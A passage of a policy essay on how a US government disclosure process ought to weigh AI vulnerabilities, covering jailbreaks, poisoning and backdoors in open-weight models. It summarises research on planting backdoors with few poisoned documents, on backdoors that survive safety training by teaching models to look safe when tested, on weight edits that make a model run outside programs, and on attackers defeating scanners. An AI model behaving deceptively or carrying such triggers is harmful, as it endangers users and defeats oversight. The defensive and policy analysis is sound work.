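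But a large supply of flaws also weakens the case for disclosure. Ablon and Bogart point out that fixing one flaw may protect users only modestly if there is usually another. Lohn wrote that even well-trained models have a seemingly infinite supply of imperfections. An official who discloses one jailbreak prompt among thousands therefore gives up little and protects few people. Disclosure matters more for a general method such as AISI's automated search, because the method is harder to replace and developers can use it to test their defences against a whole family of attacks.

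Secrets can leak, as the NSA's did. Disclosure also has risks, and Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. The agency that wants to use the flaw will probably also supply the estimate of *v*, which it has an incentive to inflate. The formula can't correct for this, but other departments might if they can see and question the estimate.

### When rivals and domestic firms run the same model

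Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, and both a Chinese government office and several American banks use it. An NSA analyst finds a prompt injection that works on all of their copies. The NSA could use it to collect intelligence from the office, but a criminal could use it to rob the banks.

An analyst can study a downloaded copy of an open-weight model without the developer noticing. Lohn compares having an exact copy of a model to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. But Chinese intelligence officers and criminals can download the model too, so someone else is likely to find the same flaw sooner than if the weights were secret.

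Disseminating a flaw ordinarily means telling the vendor, which in this case is Chinese. If China's reporting rules cover the flaw, the vendor would have two days to report it to the industry ministry. The Chinese government might then protect its own office, and could use the flaw against the American banks before the banks respond. Even if the rules don't apply, the vendor couldn't repair the banks' copies.

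The government could instead advise the banks to restrict what the model can do, without describing the flaw. The Charter allows this. In the jailbreak example, suppose private advice would prevent 25% of the harm and full disclosure 30%. Disclosure would then prevent only another 5% of the harm, worth 5 a month, and the government would gain more by advising the banks and continuing to use the flaw. This works only if officials know who runs the model and the advice stays private. Advice to five large banks might stay private, but advice to thousands of small firms probably wouldn't.

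A general public warning, like the one CAISI published about DeepSeek's models, would reach everyone, including the Chinese office. Officials have a political reason to publish one, because the March 2026 strategy promises to criticise foreign AI platforms that censor, spy on or deceive people, and to slow their spread, according to law.co.il's *Trump Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy and AI Policy* (2026). A warning might also persuade American firms to stop using the model, which would reduce the harm from this flaw and later ones.

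A public warning wouldn't necessarily end the NSA's access. The Chinese office might ignore the warning or be unable to replace a model built into its systems, in which case the US government would keep part of *v* after disclosure. But officials shouldn't count on this, because a well-run military unit would probably react faster than a small American firm.

If an American company had released the model, telling the vendor would be less risky, but both the Chinese office and the banks could get any corrected version. In both cases the board would need to know how many American organisations run the model and what they let it do. The Treasury and Commerce are better placed than the NSA to find out, but they can do so only if somebody tells them that the flaw exists.

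## How backdoors and poisoned training data differ from accidental flaws

The Charter defends keeping some flaws secret partly by arguing that the US government "has not created these vulnerabilities". That argument is reasonable for coding mistakes and jailbreaks, which nobody intended. A backdoor is deliberate, so what a government should do about it depends on who planted it.

An agency might learn that a developer's training data is easy to tamper with, although nobody has done so yet. This is a weakness in how the developer builds models. Or the agency might learn that a foreign intelligence service has already planted a backdoor, which is both a flaw and evidence of a hostile operation. If the agency planted the backdoor itself, it has nothing to discover, so a process for newly discovered flaws never starts.

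### How little poison a model needs

Lohn gives the example of a manufacturer whose ordering system learns from past demand. An adversary poisons the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan in one month, the system sends Syria only half its usual supply of oil for tanks the following month. The adversary can then cause a shortage in Syria by arranging a large shipment of screws to Kazakhstan.

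*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested. Researchers for Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

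Producing gibberish is much simpler than leaving a security check out of a program, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex backdoors need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

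Poisoning a finished model can be very cheap. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code that attackers could take over. She found larger models easier to poison, but *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found no clear pattern by size across about 800 backdoored models. In the largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, a backdoor that made the model disparage a named person worked every time, whereas the best one for making its general tone negative worked 8% of the time.

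The fact that models can be poisoned is public and would not qualify for equities review, but a specific route into one company's data might. Suppose the NSA learns that a developer copies an obscure website into its training data without checking it. The NSA might want to use the website to poison a rival's model, but the developer could prevent this by dropping the site or keeping better records of where its data comes from, which Alhajjar and colleagues recommend. This case would suit the Equities Review Board well because the developer could fix the weakness once told about it.

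### Backdoors that survive training or resist inspection

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive standard safety training. They gave models hidden behaviours, such as writing exploitable code when a trigger appeared, then tried to train them away. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors persisted even through training on attacks meant to expose them. Sometimes this training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after the models' main training, so the result does not show whether a few hundred poisoned web pages would have the same lasting effect.

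*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In a hypothetical example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm can then sell customers a way to get any loan approved by slightly changing the amount they ask for.

They describe two ways to do this. The first works on any classifier and relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge the signature, a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers will never find an application that the altered classifier treats differently from an honest one. The second backdoor remains undetectable even if the bank inspects the weights and the training data. The proof for this second method covers only two simple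 kinds of model: networks with a single hidden layer, and models that pass data through randomly chosen waves before classifying it. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

Both methods require a dishonest trainer. In the second, the trainer secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from, which someone who only adds documents to a dataset cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Their theorem is a good reason to be careful about who trains a bank's model, but it does not prove that inspection cannot detect poisoning in a chatbot.

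Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, adds a limit on what poisoning can hide. If a model can learn from labelled examples when to misbehave, a defender with the model's weights can learn the same rule from similar examples, and needs no more of them than the attacker used. The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs that set off the backdoor, so it does not help a defender who has never seen the trigger.

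An attacker with access to a model's file can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion parameters. The model worked normally on a server for three turns. After a "connection refused" error, it issued a command to download and run an outside program. Kaneko's proof does not cover this kind of backdoor, because the attacker writes it directly into the weights.

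### What the 2026 work on detection and removal changes

Defenders used to need the poisoned data, examples of the bad behaviour or a good guess about the trigger. Several methods published in 2026 need none of these.

Microsoft released a scanner in February that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write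 insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts near that subject stood out, so an investigator could have worked towards the trigger without knowing it in advance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain some. It might contain none close to an obscure trigger. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and an investigator may not know which models are clean.

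In Hughes and colleagues' tests, no method found every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 tests, even though the researchers had included it among the candidates. Many high-ranking words were jailbreaks, which are common in poorly protected models.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the backdoor's trigger from the weights of two small models in all 14 ordinary cases. When Khilar acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to defeat it, the method failed both times, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. An intelligence service would probably test its backdoor against published scanners before using it, so the results for ordinary backdoors are only weak evidence that scanners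 would detect the service's backdoor.

Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features reliably detected the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Changing other features, in the channel that carries information from layer to layer, could stop it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that such triggers partly reuse the components that models normally use to choose a language, so removing those components could damage normal use.

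Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. This cut the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed a model's tone were harder to remove. When the researchers removed 90% of a model, its general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, but the tone backdoors became more effective.

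An agency that hears of a backdoor in an open-weight model can now look for it without the developer's help. If it finds the trigger, it has evidence it can show to others, but a scan that finds nothing does not rule out a backdoor. For users, switching to another model is usually simpler than repairing the one they have. Switching works better against a backdoor than against a jailbreak, because a jailbreak may also work on the replacement, while a backdoor normally stays with one set of weights and the models built from it.

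### How the Charter treats a planted backdoor

A backdoor could qualify as a zero-day if an outsider poisoned the developer's data, because the developer doesn't know about it. If the developer planted the backdoor, the Charter would count it as publicly known even though none of the model's users know about it, and disclosing it to the developer would reveal that it had been found. An amended Charter should treat a backdoor as unknown until the model's users know about it, and let the board choose whom to tell.

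Backdoors also change the usual argument about rediscovery. For an accidental flaw, officials estimate how soon an adversary will find it. An adversary who planted a backdoor already knows about it, so officials have to estimate when the adversary will use it.

The agency itself may be unable to use the backdoor. It would need the trigger, and for some backdoors even that would not be enough. With the signature method that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, someone can watch the attacker use the backdoor repeatedly and still be unable to produce a new input that works. In such a case, secrecy helps the agency only by protecting its source or letting it watch the adversary.

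The Charter does not cover backdoors the government plants itself. Major Aaron Conti's proposal to corrupt rival military AI, for example, would use the government's authority for covert action, which requires the president's approval. Before creating such a flaw, officials should still ask some of the board's questions, above all who else will run the model. Poisoned data can end up in models the government never meant to affect, and Americans may download an open-weight model built for a foreign army.

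A backdoor may also respond to more inputs than its maker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to phrases about Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama triggered the misbehaviour too, in up to 97% of cases. A backdoor meant to activate in one country's defence ministry might similarly activate in another's.

Planting backdoors in secret could also interfere with the government's own testing. If CAISI found an American backdoor in a foreign model, it might publish the finding without knowing whose it was, since the Charter exempts researchers who intend to disclose rapidly. Treasury and Commerce would therefore have good reason to want a say before the government plants a backdoor in anything civilians might use. Intelligence officers would reply that telling more departments makes a leak more likely. Review by a small group that includes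 one official responsible for civilian users would be a reasonable compromise.

### A backdoor whose trigger nobody knows

Suppose the CIA has a source inside a foreign intelligence service. He reports that the service has planted a backdoor in an open-weight coding model that thousands of companies, including American banks, have downloaded. He doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor does. Only a dozen of his colleagues know about the operation.

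The banks may be installing code with deliberate holes, so they have a strong interest in being warned. The CIA wants to protect its source, because a public warning would prompt the foreign service to look for a leak among a dozen people. It also wants to learn whom the service intends to attack. The developer is probably innocent and could lose its customers over one unconfirmed report. If an ally supplied the source's report, the ally would expect to be consulted. An older U.S. government equities policy (2015) expressly mentioned flaws that foreign allies had disclosed.

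Government testers should first compare the popular copies of the model with the developer's original. If somebody altered only a copy on a download site, the site can remove it and users can download the original. If the original has the backdoor, the testers can scan it.

A successful scan would let the government warn the public based on its own tests, without mentioning the source. The foreign service might still wonder why the Americans had picked that model. CAISI could make the choice less suspicious by scanning the 50 most popular open-weight models and publishing all the results.

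If the scan finds nothing, officials have only the source's word. They could then choose among the following, most of which the Charter already allows:

| Option | Protection for users | Danger to the source | Chance to watch the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | None | Lowest | Continues |
| Tell other agencies and allies in secret | Government systems only | Grows with each recipient | Continues |
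| Advise the largest banks to stop using the model, without saying why | Good for those banks | Moderate, since several would drop it at once | Continues elsewhere |
| Get the developer to inspect its training data by an indirect route | Slow and uncertain | Moderate | Continues until the developer acts |
| Warn the public about the model | Widest | Highest | Probably ends |

Officials could also give the banks more general advice, such as having people review all code written by AI and denying coding models access to the internet. This would protect the banks from some backdoors, whichever model they use, and give the foreign service little reason to suspect a leak. But reviewers miss things, and a bank that doesn't know about a specific threat may put off following the advice.

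Suppose the board agrees to restrict the information, and the CIA then reports that the foreign service is using the backdoor. The Charter requires a discussion to start by the next business day, so a report that arrives on Friday evening could wait until Monday, even though the backdoor that Papailiopoulos built needed only an error message to make a model run an outside program. The rule also sets no deadline for warning anybody.

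The CIA may never see the backdoor in use. A missing security check in a bank's code looks like a programmer's mistake, and without the trigger nobody can connect it to the model. The first sign of its use may be another message from the source. Officials who plan to watch the adversary should agree in advance on what would make them stop, and have a warning ready to send. It would also be sensible to set a deadline, such as 30 days, after which they will warn users unless the board votes to wait longer.

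Incident warning is the best default in this case because an adversary has already attacked the model and the people running it need to know. Counterintelligence officers, who detect and frustrate foreign spies, should advise on how to word and time the warning so that it doesn't expose the source. They should not decide alone whether to delay it, because a delay benefits their service but puts the banks at risk. Equities review is useful for that decision, since the Treasury could argue for the banks. The board would need to meet within a day or two, as the Charter permits in urgent cases.

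A counterintelligence officer could reasonably disagree. He knows the source by name and knows what will happen if the service catches him, whereas the harm to the banks may never come. He might also argue that the source will probably provide the trigger if he stays in place, which would protect far more people than a vague warning now. A bank regulator would reply that the source may never learn the trigger, and that the banks could have replaced the model in the meantime.

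They may also disagree about the evidence. One report from one person might be mistaken, or the foreign service might have invented the backdoor to find out who was leaking. A public warning would then ruin an honest developer and expose the source without protecting anyone. These doubts support quiet precautions at the banks while the testers look for the backdoor. They are a weaker reason to tell nobody, because the banks can switch to another model fairly cheaply and switch back if the report is false.
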